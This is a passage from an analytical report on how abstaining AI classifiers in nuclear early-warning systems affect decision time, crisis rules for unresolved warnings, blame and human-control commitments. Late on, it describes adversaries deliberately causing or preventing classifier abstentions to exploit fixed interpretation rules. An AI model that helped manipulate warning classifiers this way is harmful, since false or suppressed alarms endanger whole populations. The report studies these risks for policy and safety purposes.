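Their reasons are therefore more informative than the count. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited the *Nuclear Biscuit* transcripts, which cover what participants did in the simulation and the interviews afterwards. Researchers could use the transcripts, set for release in December 2025, to check whether people who questioned the warning took longer to decide and whether they launched less often.

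The participants were not presidents, and nobody died as a result of their choices. They may have resembled presidents in their lack of practice. The researchers found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in a realistic drill, although others had occasionally joined table-top exercises. The participants may also have had more time than a president would. Borger had nearly 13 minutes left when the general appeared, and the outline of Riles's interview mentions seven minutes to decide, whereas Lewis estimates that a real president would have two or three.

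Weiner later ran a survey experiment to test whether the list of options had pushed people towards launching. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was a listed option. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that these people had wanted a fourth option but hadn't had the presence of mind to ask for it. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente argue in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* for putting "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options.

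A flag gives a president a reason to wait, but a president who is looking at three strike plans may not see waiting as an option, so the flag could add to the worry without changing the speed of the decision. A survey can't reproduce the stress of a real crisis, where an extra line on the page might have less effect. It might also have more, because people under stress have more trouble thinking of options for themselves.

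Participants in a European Leadership Network (2026) workshop, including military advisers from the organisation's network of younger professionals, used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The workshop explored how human and machine biases interact rather than how long people take to decide after a classifier abstains.

### Would AI give leaders more time?

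Messmer writes that using AI in early warning could reduce risk "by allowing leaders more time to make decisions and to de-escalate", because AI can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse data more comprehensively. Messmer also warns that operators might lack the time or information to challenge a wrong answer.

In Marsh's timeline, the computer label and the first conference together took two and a half minutes and were over at least a minute before the radar confirmed the attack. If a classifier did the labelling instantly and made the conference unnecessary, the officers would spend the extra two and a half minutes waiting for the radar, which would still detect the missiles at the same time. After the radar report, the classifier could shorten only the commander's confidence assessment, which took 30 seconds.

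A classifier could save more time if the commander trusted it enough to act on satellite data alone. By Marsh's figures, that would give the president up to three more minutes in an ICBM attack. By Lewis's estimate, three minutes would at least double the time the president has to consider the warning. But the warning would be less reliable, because the commander would have to give up dual phenomenology, and a false alarm in the satellite data would reach the president without a radar check.

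Better communications or shorter briefings, with or without AI, might recover some of the minutes that separate Marsh's estimate from Lewis's, but a classifier for sensor data wouldn't. Messmer also mentions intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Software that detected preparations for an attack hours before a launch could give a leader far more time than any improvement to the steps after launch. But it would have to interpret ambiguous activity, and a false alarm hours in advance might start a crisis.

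Even when a classifier saves time, it does so mainly on the easy cases, because it abstains on the hard ones. Suppose officers now take two minutes over every event. A new classifier settles 90% of events in ten seconds and flags the other 10%, which take the officers four minutes because they make extra checks. The average falls from 120 seconds to 33, so an evaluation that reported only the average would show a large gain, even though every hard case would take twice as long. A warning serious enough to reach the president is more likely to be among those hard cases than among easy ones such as reflections and test launches.

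The time a classifier saves on easy cases doesn't give officers more time to judge a hard one. Having it dismiss false tracks may leave them less tired and less used to false alarms, which could help them decide faster when a hard case comes. But crews would also get less practice working through the procedure together if the classifier removed most of the routine missile display conferences.

In a single event with many objects in the air at once, officers could use the time saved on some tracks to examine others. A classifier that correctly labelled 180 of 200 tracks would leave them 20 to examine. But tracks from the same attack or the same fault tend to look unfamiliar for the same reason. If one missile of a new type raised a novelty flag, the other 199 probably would too, and the officers would have to examine all 200 or treat them as one event that the classifier couldn't assess.

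Messmer's examples from conventional warfare suggest that fast software doesn't guarantee people time to check its output. American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were in the loop, and operators of the Israeli target-identification system Lavender reportedly lacked time to verify its recommendations. An abstaining classifier would at least show officers which cases needed checking. But if it abstained in one second and the old computers took 30 seconds to produce a label, officers would gain 29 seconds for a check that could easily take two minutes.

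## Would an unresolved warning be treated as no attack or as an attack?

In the early 1980s, American officers seem to have treated an unresolved warning as no attack in peacetime, but in a crisis they might have counted it as evidence of an attack. Such rules matter for an abstaining classifier because a warning it flags stays unresolved until someone or something else settles it. Researchers who modelled accidental nuclear war with NORAD's figures for the same years reached very different results, largely because they assumed different rules for unresolved warnings.

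### The same alarms under different rules

Marsh wrote partly in reply to a 1984 study by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey of Illinois State University. By her account, they defined launch on warning as a rule that if officers can't call a situation a non-threat, it counts as a threat and the missiles are launched. They counted as false alarms the missile display conferences on possible threats, of which NORAD recorded 255 in 1983, and estimated how often one would take too long to resolve. In their model, retaliation was automatic once an alarm had lasted past the point at which the silo missiles had to be used or lost. Under that rule, an abstention has the same result as the answer "attack" unless somebody overrules it in time.

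Marsh objected that NORAD didn't work that way. Officers who saw a possible launch called the sensor site. If the site's display was empty, NORAD looked for the fault and went no further. If the site confirmed the launch but no second kind of sensor did, the commander could report only low confidence, and the officers kept watching until confirmation came or the sensors lost the object. A separate computer system controlled the missiles, and only the president could order a launch. If a warning was still unresolved at the deadline, no launch followed unless the president chose to act on the warning.

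Marsh had better evidence about procedure than Sennott and Crissey, since NORAD had supplied information for her thesis, but she was describing peacetime. Sennott and Crissey later restricted their argument to crises in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), which they wrote with Michael Wallace. The three suggested that both superpowers believed a serious crisis would force them to adopt launch on warning. If so, they calculated, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50% of the time during a lengthy crisis.

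Marsh's own estimates depend on how much evidence a president would require before launching. If a low-confidence warning from one kind of sensor were enough, any of the six alarms that led to threat assessment conferences might have started a war. Six alarms in seven years is about one every 14 months, but Marsh counted them as one a year and gave one year as the shortest expected wait for an accidental launch. The expected wait could be longer because an alarm would also have to last long enough, without confirmation, to persuade the president.

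If both kinds of sensor must agree, two false alarms have to overlap. Marsh allowed 30 minutes for an ICBM's flight and three for carrying out the launch order, so the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive at random, once a year on average, the probability of that is about

27 / (365 × 24 × 60) = 0.000051,

or one in 19,467. At one alarm a year, the expected wait is 19,467 years. For a submarine's missile the window is nine minutes and the wait is 58,400 years. Marsh considered even these figures too short, because her calculation also counts two alarms from the same kind of sensor, which wouldn't satisfy the rule.

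On these figures, an abstention that withholds the second confirmation is very safe in a false alarm, because the warning stays at low confidence and the president probably doesn't launch. The same abstention during a real attack would also leave the president with a low-confidence warning.

### One cause for two alarms

The figure of 19,467 years depends on the assumption that false alarms in the satellites and the radars are independent and so coincide only by chance. Marsh stated this assumption and also left out sabotage and human error. A single cause that affects both sensors would make double alarms much more common. If one false alarm in 1,000 had such a cause, a double alarm would occur about once in 1,000 years, and if one in 50 did, about once in 50 years.

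Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, points out that the two-sensor rule can't screen out an error that arises outside the sensors, such as the faulty chip of June 1980, or a real missile with a harmless purpose or a different target, because it has both a hot exhaust and a radar track. Barrett's examples of such missiles include the ballistic missiles that more and more countries own, and American ICBMs converted to carry conventional warheads, which Russian sensors might not distinguish from nuclear ones.

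The Cold War system had a partial safeguard against processing errors. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), duty officers at the other command posts had two sets of displays, one showing data directly from the satellites and coastal radars and one showing NORAD's analysis of all the sensors. A fault in NORAD's messages could make missiles appear on the second set while the first showed none.

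A classifier could weaken that safeguard. If it processed the sensor data before the data reached either display, an error would appear on both. Separate classifiers for satellite and radar data might not help, since engineers might train both on the same simulated attacks. If the simulations were wrong about a new kind of missile, both classifiers might report "no attack", or both might abstain. If both abstained during a real attack, the centre would have no positive indication from either sensor, and under the peacetime rule the officers would have no confirmed threat to report.

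People can take into account that two alarms may have the same cause when they suspect it. Marsh noted that if officers have already judged one alarm to be false, a second alarm supports the idea that the system has failed. This reasoning is sensible when the same fault could have produced both alarms, but it would be disastrous if a real attack followed a false alarm.

### When missing information counts as a warning

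The rule may change in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) relies mainly on Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, for its account of American procedure under high tension. Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive indications from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a positive indication from either the satellites or the radars would be enough.

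Blair added that NORAD worried enough about saboteurs and jamming to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack. Taken literally, the two rules together mean that alarming intelligence and an unexplained outage could produce a high-confidence assessment even if no sensor had detected a missile.

The table applies Blair's account to a hypothetical centre with one classifier for each kind of sensor. In the crisis column, intelligence already counts as one positive indication.

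| Satellite classifier | Radar classifier | Assessment in calm | Assessment in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack" | "Attack" | High confidence | High confidence |
| "Attack" | Abstains | Low confidence | High confidence |
| Abstains | Nothing detected | No confirmed threat | High confidence, if an abstention counts as an outage |

In the second row, the abstention prevents a high-confidence assessment in calm periods. It makes no difference in a crisis, because the satellite and the intelligence already satisfy the rule. In the third row, the abstention could itself provide the last piece of evidence needed to conclude that an attack is under way.

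It's hard to know how far to trust this account. Blair's book, *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, draws on discussions with many American and Russian experts, which outsiders can't easily check, and the practice it describes is decades old. Hayes mentions no such rule in his summary of the 2011 Strategic Command instruction, but he had only the redacted version.

There is some evidence that outages have caused alarm. In *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller quote a 1962 newspaper report about the night a warning system failed in November 1961, during the Berlin crisis. For four minutes it seemed that the United States might be under attack, and SAC rushed aircraft loaded with hydrogen bombs onto runways around the world. But SAC's commander suspected a signal failure and didn't alert the president. The outage was therefore treated as a possible attack when readying the bombers, but as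 a fault when deciding whether to launch. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a case in which people suspected an enemy too quickly. When infrared warning satellites were new, a fire at a broken gas pipeline looked like an attempt to jam a sensor with a laser.

An abstention, like an outage, leaves the centre without an answer it expected. An enemy might have caused either one, and officers may not know the cause until they investigate. An outage that outlasts the deadline also leaves the commander in much the same position as an unresolved abstention.

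Unlike a sensor outage, a classifier's abstention leaves officers with a working sensor. Those with access to the raw data can examine them, and the object may become easier to identify as it flies. An abstention usually concerns one event rather than everything the sensor could have seen. The classifier can also report whether the input was ambiguous or unfamiliar, information that an outage does not provide. These differences matter only if the commander's screen distinguishes an abstention from a loss of data. If both appear as a blank or as "status unknown", an officer who has learned the rule for outages might apply it to abstentions too.

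An abstention can also be more alarming than an outage. A hot point of light that the classifier can't identify is at least weak evidence of a missile, while a satellite failure over an empty ocean provides none. Barrett's RAND paper describes a hypothetical case in which one follows the other. A Russian satellite detects flares near American missile fields but can't tell launches from fires or reflected sunlight, and then orbital debris hits it. Operators in Moscow have to decide whether the satellite went silent because of an accident or sabotage, and the unresolved detection makes sabotage seem more likely.

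### Russian rules

Russian procedure seems to have had a similar provision. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quotes a source that says Russian doctrine allowed an attack on key parts of the warning or command system during a crisis to justify considering a first strike. The source also says that Russian radars alone could generate a "missile attack" signal, although the criteria might be stricter and the tracking time longer than when a satellite had detected the launch. Requiring stronger radar evidence when satellite confirmation is missing is more careful than treating its absence as evidence of an attack.

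*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a system that relied much less on warning. In normal peacetime operation, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If leaders believed an alarm, they could issue a "preliminary command", which connected the channels for sending an order. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation, which it normally expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, leaders could choose not to retaliate.

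If a warning stayed unresolved, this system fell back on a sensor that detected explosions, and by default it did not launch. An abstaining classifier would have made little difference to the final decision, but it might have affected the preliminary command, for which Podvig thinks the threshold was not very high. That command carried some risk because it also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

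Soviet operators also expected their equipment to fail. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent a combat alert order to about 30 missile-force command centres, and only one obeyed it. In January 1978 a radar commander ran a training program during an official's visit without telling headquarters. The General Staff received an alarm about a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact. Podvig concludes that operators tended to interpret ambiguous signals as malfunctions. He adds that they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which helped them dismiss alarms in calmer times. They would not have that reason to doubt an alarm during a long crisis.

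Russia's doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable data about incoming ballistic missiles since at least 2020. Podvig reads this as a clear sign that launch on warning is possible, but not that Russia prefers it, and he thinks the basic procedure probably hasn't changed. If he is right, an abstention would be less dangerous in Russia than the American crisis rule suggests. If the doctrine describes what commanders now intend to do, Russian leaders might have to interpret a flag before any explosion could show whether the attack was real.

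### What the crisis rule does to the risk

Barrett and colleagues included the change of rule in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accidental launch. In calm periods, an alarm can contribute to an accidental launch only if it reaches a threat assessment conference. In a crisis, an unresolved alarm from a missile display conference can contribute too. They based the crisis rule partly on an analogy with the outages that Blair described, which were about as frequent and as long as unresolved conferences. They cite no document stating that NORAD treated the two alike.

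They assumed that the time needed to resolve a conference follows an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and a few last much longer. If y is the average time to resolve an alarm and w is the time before leaders must decide, then

probability that the alarm is still unresolved = e^(−w/y).

In the model, the most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. For an American leader in a crisis, the most likely value of w is 20.25 minutes for an ICBM and 3.25 minutes for a submarine's missile. With those values, 0.3% of ICBM alarms and 40% of submarine alarms would still be unresolved when the leader had to decide. The model assumes a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days, during which officers would hold nine to 21 conferences at the 1983 rate. If all 21 concerned submarines, about eight would be unresolved at the deadline, and if all 21 concerned ICBMs, one would be unresolved in about 15 crises.

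If a flag made officers check more carefully and raised the average time from 3.5 minutes to five, the unresolved share of ICBM alarms would rise from 0.3% to 1.7%, and that of submarine alarms from 40% to 52%. The extra unresolved cases would all count as no attack under the peacetime rule, but would add to the apparent evidence of attack under the crisis rule. A classifier that settled most alarms quickly and correctly would reduce the unresolved share, so the net effect depends on how the flagged alarms compare with the resolved ones in number and time taken.

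With all possible routes to war included, the model's median estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by either country is 0.009 a year, or about one in 110. The mean is 0.02, and the 90% interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.07. About half of the risk comes from crises, although the model's inputs imply that they take up well under 1% of the time. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm periods, the median fell to 0.003.

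The interval is wide because the model is based on little evidence. Its alarm rates come from NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian systems work much like American ones and that most of the model's variables are uncorrelated, but a crisis could easily produce more alarms, slower resolution and more nervous leaders at once. They checked the result against the 37 years without an accidental war, but that record can rule out only an annual probability above about 0.08. They advise readers to put more weight on ranges and trends than on particular values.

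The least certain input is the probability that leaders would launch after a false alarm reached them. The model starts by treating every probability as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. For calm periods, it then relies on one case, the Norwegian research rocket of January 1995, after which President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase. Because that case ended without a launch, it lowers the average to one in three. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin activated the briefcase that day, and reports some evidence that officials demonstrated it to him the day after. If the case were removed for that reason, the average would return to one in two. The estimated risk would rise because the incident was less serious than assumed, which shows how little data the estimate rests on.

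### Two standards for the same satellites

The American instruction of 2011 requires "unambiguous" warning for the president but allows more false reports in regional warning, described there as "assured". Whether an uncertain warning is sent therefore depends on the recipient. Hayes adds that when the missile warning centre summarises a regional launch, it gives users a "worst case" and identifies any information it knows to be false.

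The two standards imply opposite responses to an abstention. A regional centre would probably report the event as a missile and correct the report later, whereas the strategic system should wait for something clearer. Both choices make sense given the consequences of a mistake. Troops who take shelter because of a false alarm lose a few minutes, while a missed missile could kill them. A false alarm to the president could start a nuclear war.

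However, regional and strategic warning use the same infrared satellites and share some ground stations. Hayes fears that regional errors could now spread through a centralised network in seconds, whereas looser connections between commands used to dampen them. If a regional centre turned an abstention into a worst-case report, an officer in the strategic system might see the report without the abstention flag and mistake it for independent evidence, when it came from the same satellite detection.

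The instruction also leaves the regional operator no neutral choice when a classifier abstains, because reporting a missile that doesn't exist is a "false report" and failing to report a real one is a "mission failure". In peacetime, operators must take two actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, a site commander may reduce this to one, which makes it easier to release an uncertain report when a mistake would be most dangerous.

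### The flag as evidence of attack

Officers could try to avoid a fixed rule and treat the flag as evidence, which would count for more or less depending on the situation. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds of attack after the flag = odds before × (probability of a flag in an attack / probability of a flag in a harmless event).

If the classifier abstains on 50% of attacks and 5% of harmless events, an abstention is ten times as likely in an attack, so it multiplies the odds of attack by ten. If the classifier recognises attacks well and abstains on only 1% of them, but on 10% of harmless events, an abstention divides the odds by ten. The table shows both cases with invented starting odds.

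| | Odds before the flag | Flag likelier in an attack | Flag likelier in a harmless event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 100,000 |
| Crisis | 1 to 20 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 200 |

In calm periods, the flag makes little practical difference because an attack remains very unlikely either way. In a crisis, the same classifier's flag either raises the probability of attack to one in three or lowers it to about one in 200.

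Odds of 1 to 2 are still far too low to justify a launch. Under the earlier illustrative assumption that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed attack, the odds would have to reach 10 to 1. A radar detection 20 times more likely in an attack than otherwise would raise them to that level. In a calm period, the same flag and detection would give odds of only 1 to 50. In a crisis, then, the flag could make the next piece of evidence decisive, though it would not cause a launch by itself.

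Blair's any-two rule is much cruder. It counts an outage or an intelligence report in full, whether the report makes an attack slightly more likely or hundreds of times more likely. With the invented figures above, alarming intelligence and a flag would together give a one-in-three chance of attack. NORAD would call that high confidence if it treated the flag as an outage.

Nobody knows which column of the table applies, because engineers can test the classifier only on simulated attacks. If the simulations are accurate, the classifier may recognise a real attack easily, so a novelty flag should be reassuring. If a real attack looks different from the simulations, the classifier may flag it as novel, so a flag should be alarming. Officers couldn't find out during the event whether the simulations were accurate, so they couldn't tell whether a flag was evidence for or against an attack.

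The ratio also changes with the kind of event. A classifier might abstain on 50% of attacks and 5% of harmless events, most of which are ordinary. A flag would then be ten times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event. But if the classifier abstains on 40% of the odd harmless events that lead to a conference, a flag on an event that has led to one is only 1.25 times as likely in an attack, and would move the crisis odds from 1:20 to 1:16. Officers who multiplied the odds by ten would be counting the strangeness of the event twice, once when they called the conference and again when they saw the flag.

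A crisis could reduce the ratio further. With conventional missiles in the air, forces on the move and perhaps some jamming, many events that are not nuclear attacks would be unlike those in the classifier's training data. The classifier would flag more events just as officers became more inclined to take flags seriously.

Several flags at once raise the same problem of independence as Marsh's two sensors. Three independent flags, each ten times more likely in an attack than otherwise, would turn 1-to-20 odds of an attack into 50-to-1 odds. If one cause produced all three, they count as a single flag, and the odds become 1 to 2. An officer would need to know what caused the flags to choose between those figures, and a flag alone doesn't show that.

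People may not update in this way. The clinicians described earlier seemed to take a deferral as a sign of health. An officer who already expects an attack might just as easily take a deferral as a sign that one is under way.

### Raised alerts and deliberate abstentions

An unresolved warning can have effects long before anyone considers a launch, as when fighters took off in November 1979 and bomber crews started their engines in June 1980. Commanders can take such steps while still unsure because the steps are reversible. In deciding whether to take them, treating an abstention as a possible attack is a reasonable precaution.

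If one country prepares its bombers because a classifier has abstained, the other country's analysts may see the preparations but not the reason for them. Marsh describes early warning as including information about enemy forces as they prepare for an attack, and an American intelligence history cited by Barrett and colleagues records that Soviet strategic forces went on alert three times in September and October 1962. Under a rule like the one Blair described, the bomber preparations could count as a positive indication from intelligence, and one doubtful sensor reading would then be enough for high confidence. The second country might raise its own alert, which would appear to confirm the first country's fears. An article from the Future of Life Institute describes a similar process, a "re-alerting race", in which countries rush to put missiles back on alert during a crisis.

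A conventional war would make the signals harder to interpret. Barrett warns that if conventional attacks damaged the warning sensors of a country that relies on launch on warning, the country could come under pressure to use its missiles before it lost them. A classifier would probably abstain more often when its data came from damaged sensors. These abstentions would accurately reflect the poor data, but leaders might take them as signs that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

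An adversary might also cause abstentions on purpose. If the victim treats unresolved warnings as no attack, an attacker gains from making the classifier unsure, because the time for a reply runs out while the warning is unresolved. This is a reason for the outage rule, since treating interference as a sign of attack makes interference more dangerous for the attacker. But under the same rule, a third party could interfere to provoke a war between two other countries or make one of them panic. Barrett mentions terrorists and other "intelligent adversaries" who might exploit warning systems and the responses to them, although in the 2013 model nuclear terrorism was a much less likely cause of accidental war than ordinary false alarms.

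Deliberate interference also makes the flag less useful as evidence. Engineers might estimate from peacetime data and simulations that a flag is ten times more likely during an attack than otherwise. That ratio falls if an adversary can produce flags without attacking. If an attacker can avoid producing them, the absence of a flag also becomes less reassuring. An adversary that can discover a fixed rule for interpreting abstentions has a reason to cause or prevent them.

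## Who answers for the launch decision once the classifier has deferred?

The president would still answer for a launch order, but if the classifier defers, other people would answer for the judgment behind it. Deferral can shift the task of assessing the warning, the authority to act on it, and the blame for a bad outcome, and any of these can shift without the others.

In the US system, only the president can order a nuclear launch, whether or not the classifier abstains, but an abstention changes who has to judge the warning. If the classifier abstains during sensor processing, an operator has to decide what the satellite detected. If it abstains later, NORAD's commander has to decide how much confidence to report, and if the commander can't resolve the doubt, the president has to judge the evidence as well as choose a response. In the Soviet system, an unresolved warning could also have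 shifted some of the launch authority to a reserve command post through the "preliminary command".

Blame is harder to predict, because other people assign it afterwards, knowing how things turned out.

### The moral crumple zone

The argument for deferring to people starts from the idea that machines can't be held accountable. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, a chapter on military AI by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, repeats a principle from the debate on autonomous weapons, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Officers can treat the label as the judgment if the classifier always answers, but when it abstains, a particular person has to make the judgment and knows it. Abstention also leaves a clearer record. If the log shows that the classifier gave no answer at 02:31 and the commander reported low confidence at 02:33, an inquiry can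 tell that the judgment was the commander's.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, doubts that responsibility always goes with control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people hold someone responsible who had little control over what the system did. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the machine's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, this can happen by accident or by design.

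One of Elish's cases, the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009, began with something very like a deferral. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did make mistakes, but they made them in a situation the automation could not handle, while doing a task it had left them little chance to practise.

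Early press reports wrongly blamed a technician for the missile-warning software fault of November 1979. Petrov, who correctly dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983, later said he was reprimanded for not filling in the log during the incident. He said this was because rewarding him would have drawn attention to the people who had built the faulty system.

People remember these cases because the blame seems unfair, so we can't use them to estimate how often blame is unfair. They also don't show that an operator who receives a deferral always lacks control. Petrov had some control, and he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The computer's assessment did not include this consideration. An operator deserves credit for thinking of it in time and may deserve blame for ignoring it.

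### What can an officer do in two minutes?

People usually hold someone responsible only if that person could have known better and acted differently. Whether two minutes is enough time for either depends on what the officer can see.

An operator with access to the raw data may have time for a quick check or two, such as a call to the sensor site. These checks work well for finding processing faults, as in November 1979. They work less well for the cases a well-designed classifier would defer, where the sensor has recorded something real but odd. For example, it took about a year to find the cause of the October 1979 alarm.

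An operator who can see only the classifier's output has much less to work with, and can either report the warning as uncertain or guess. If the guess is wrong, an inquiry will trace it to the operator, who had no more evidence than the classifier had when it deferred. This is close to a pure case of Elish's crumple zone. The commander is slightly better off, with advisers and perhaps a radar track. The president, who has the most authority, is probably the least able to assess the data.

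The people who chose the threshold, the fallback and the default have the most control over a late deferral, and they made those choices months or years earlier, under no time pressure. They could have known from exercises that the fallback would often miss the deadline. If it does, it seems fairer to hold them responsible than the officer on shift. But their decisions are spread across a contractor, a procurement office and a command, and none of them is present when the warning comes.

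The University of Miami School of Law's page *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes the assurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the automation, and adds that shared control is more complicated in practice. Deferral complicates it in an unusual way because the classifier gives the officer no answer to overrule. The officer fully controls the answer but may have almost no control over whether it's right.

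### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

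A classifier that abstains hardly seems to have made a mistake. If the officer then gets the answer wrong, people would probably see only the officer's error and put most of the blame on the officer. They might do so even if the classifier should have recognised the event and abstained only because someone had set its threshold too high.

Deferral seems likely to affect the officer's share of the blame differently when the alternative is a classifier that contradicts the officer. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 people read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed diagnosis. In the version about a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used. About 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleed, which was not a significant difference, and about 73%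 did when the AI had found it.

The radiologists were therefore blamed much more when the AI disagreed with them, but gained little protection when it agreed. An officer who dismisses a warning after the classifier abstains can't later be accused of ignoring a correct classification. If this comparison holds, deferral should reduce the blame for a missed attack, although the study didn't test an AI that abstained. Both experiments also asked members of the public about imaginary cases, whereas a military inquiry would know more about the procedure and have an interest in defending the equipment.

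### Who gains from an abstention?

The prospect of blame could affect how often a classifier abstains. Suppose a command judges a classifier by the share of its answers that are wrong. In the earlier invented example, abstaining on 100 of 1,000 events would cut that share from 5% to 1.1%, because 40 of the 50 errors would no longer count against the classifier. The developer's record would then look more than four times better, even if the officers let through more errors in total than before.

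Under Chow's rule, with the earlier illustrative losses, a centre that loses 0.5 from each abstention should want the classifier to abstain only when the probability of attack is between 0.5 and 0.95. A developer that loses as much as the centre from errors but only 0.01 from an abstention would do best with a range from 0.01 to 0.999. If the developer chose the range, the classifier would defer almost every case that was at all doubtful, and others would have to deal with the delay.

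Commercial pressure can also discourage abstention. Northrop Grumman promotes its filter by the number of false tracks it removes, and a filter that often abstained would be harder to sell. Which incentive is stronger depends on what the contract measures. A contract could count abstentions on events that turned out to be easy, at least for false tracks and test launches, since it eventually becomes known what those events were.

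Officers face a similar choice about passing a case upward. Let e be the probability that the officer's own answer is wrong, e′ the probability that the commander's answer would be wrong, and s the share of the blame for the commander's mistake that the officer would still bear. An officer who cared only about avoiding blame would pass the case up whenever

s × e′ < e.

Suppose the officer is wrong 10% of the time and the commander, who is further from the data, is wrong 20% of the time. If the officer takes a quarter of the blame for the commander's errors (s = 0.25), passing the case up halves the officer's expected blame, from 0.10 to 0.05. It also doubles the chance of a wrong answer and uses up time. These numbers are invented, but passing the case up reduces the officer's expected blame as long as superiors take most of the blame for what they decide.

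There are reasons to expect some of this. Under Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, a wrong answer in either direction counts against a regional operator. President Carter complained that he heard late about the November 1979 alarm, which would also have taught any subordinate to report sooner.

But NORAD's counts from those years show little sign that officers escalated cases to protect themselves. They escalated only six of 999 possible threats (0.6%). Those officers had to justify escalating a case on their own judgment. A flag from the classifier would give them a ready-made justification, and it would also be evidence against anyone who saw it and did not escalate.

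### What governments have promised

Most official commitments to human control concern the authority to use nuclear weapons, and in the United States a classifier's deferral doesn't change who holds that authority. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. The statement is a political one, and no treaty backs it.

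Congress put something similar into law a few weeks later, in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the policy, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This is narrower than the Center's description of it as a direction to keep nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", because it protects the steps that carry out a president's decision, and a warning classifier works before that decision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from a campaign group that helped develop the section, confirms that the policy allows AI in early warning. The section is also weak as law, because Emerging Technology Observatory's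 *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* entry gives its heading as a "Sense of Congress", which normally expresses an opinion without creating an enforceable duty.

The draft act for 2027 would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's text, finished on 10 June, would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". For autonomous weapons and military AI generally, it would require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026)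 reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared the committee.

The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It is unclear whether this would include needless abstentions. If it didn't, developers would have a stronger reason to make their classifiers abstain.

The broadest language comes from UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its first operative paragraph, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command and communications systems, including any that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. This wording covers the systems as well as the launch decision, so it comes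 closer to covering a classifier. The resolution isn't binding, and every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from a Singapore research school. The United States and Russia voted against it, as Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* recounts.

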